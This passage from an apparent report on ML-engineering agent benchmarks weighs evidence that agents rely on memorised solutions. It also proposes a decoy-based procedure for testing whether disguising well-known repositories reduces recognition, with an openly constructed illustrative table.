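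Together, these results make extensive copying unlikely. They are much weaker evidence about whether agents use remembered strategies, because an agent can implement a remembered strategy in new code. Chan and colleagues note the same limitation in their own check with Dolos, in which no medal-winning submission was more than 60% similar to a leading notebook.

The source of a strategy is hard to trace, as one of Brilliantov and colleagues' examples shows. In a competition to detect eye disease, Malena trained a model partly on an ensemble's predictions for unlabelled images. It did this with GLM 5.2 and with another model, Kimi K3, but none of the runs by the three other methods in the analysis did. Brilliantov and colleagues call this independent rediscovery, but they also say the technique is popular on Kaggle. The models may have worked it out from the data, known it as a general technique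 or remembered it from solutions to this competition.

As further evidence against memorization, they note that agents that could run and correct their code did much better than models that wrote a solution as text and received only error messages. A model that had memorized a solution, they argue, would not need to experiment. But a model can remember the right approach and still make mistakes when writing the program. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, agents' first attempts crashed 69.4% of the time, even though the agents had the paper and most of the code.

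### Testing whether a disguise works

An evaluator has to measure two properties of a disguise: how often models still recognise the source, and how much harder the disguise makes the task. Both measurements need code that the models can't have seen. A suitable procedure would be:

1. For each well-known repository, find or write a decoy, an unpublished repository of the same kind and size that uses the same libraries. The decoy for nanoGPT could be a private script that trains another small language model.
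2. Apply the same transformation to all the repositories and check that training stays the same.
3. Show models each repository in its original and disguised forms, without internet access. Ask which project, paper or dataset it comes from, and allow "I don't know" as an answer. Use a new session for every question, so that one version can't reveal the other.
4. Ask separately which changes are known to improve the result. A model may fail to name the project and still remember the public solution.
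5. Have an agent attempt the original and disguised versions of the unpublished repositories. The drop in its score is an estimate of the difficulty added by the disguise.
6. Do the same for the well-known repositories, and publish both drops along with the recognition rates.

The decoys are necessary because a model may name the most famous project of the right kind. If it answers "nanoGPT" for every small GPT script, it will be right about nanoGPT without having recognised anything specific. The figures in this table are constructed:

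| | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Model names the well-known repository correctly | 85% | 50% |
| Model gives that same name to the decoy | 40% | 35% |
| Difference | 45 points | 15 points |

The disguise cuts specific recognition from 45 points to 15, but the model still names the right source 50% of the time. A lucky guess is as useful to an agent as real recognition, because once the agent guesses that the script is nanoGPT, it can try the improvements it has memorized. For a task based on a very famous repository, the 50% therefore matters more than the 15 points. No disguise can lower the 50% much if the source is the obvious guess for any code of its kind.

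The question about known improvements needs the same comparison. A model that suggests a better learning-rate schedule for both nanoGPT and its decoy is probably using general knowledge, which most evaluators would want to allow. A suggestion is better evidence of recall if it matches an unusual detail of the public solution and the model never makes it for the decoy.

Testing whether a model recognizes a repository takes only a few prompts, so it makes sense to do this first. If models still identify most of the disguised repositories, the evaluator can skip the agent runs, which take far longer. A single attempt at all 75 MLE-bench competitions takes up to 1,800 hours on a graphics card, and Moukpe and colleagues allowed 24 hours of agent time per task for each combination of model and agent program. A full comparison of 20 well-known and 20 unpublished repositories, with two versions of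 each and five six-hour attempts per version, would take up to 2,400 hours.

Even then, a few repositories could determine the result. In DeltaML-Bench, the score is the percentage by which the agent improves on the baseline, and the five highest-scoring tasks accounted for 58% to 98% of all improvement, depending on the model, the agent program and the time limit. An average drop in that score would mostly reflect those five tasks. The share of attempts that beat the baseline is a safer main measure because it depends less on a few large gains, and the evaluator can publish the size of each repository's improvement separately.
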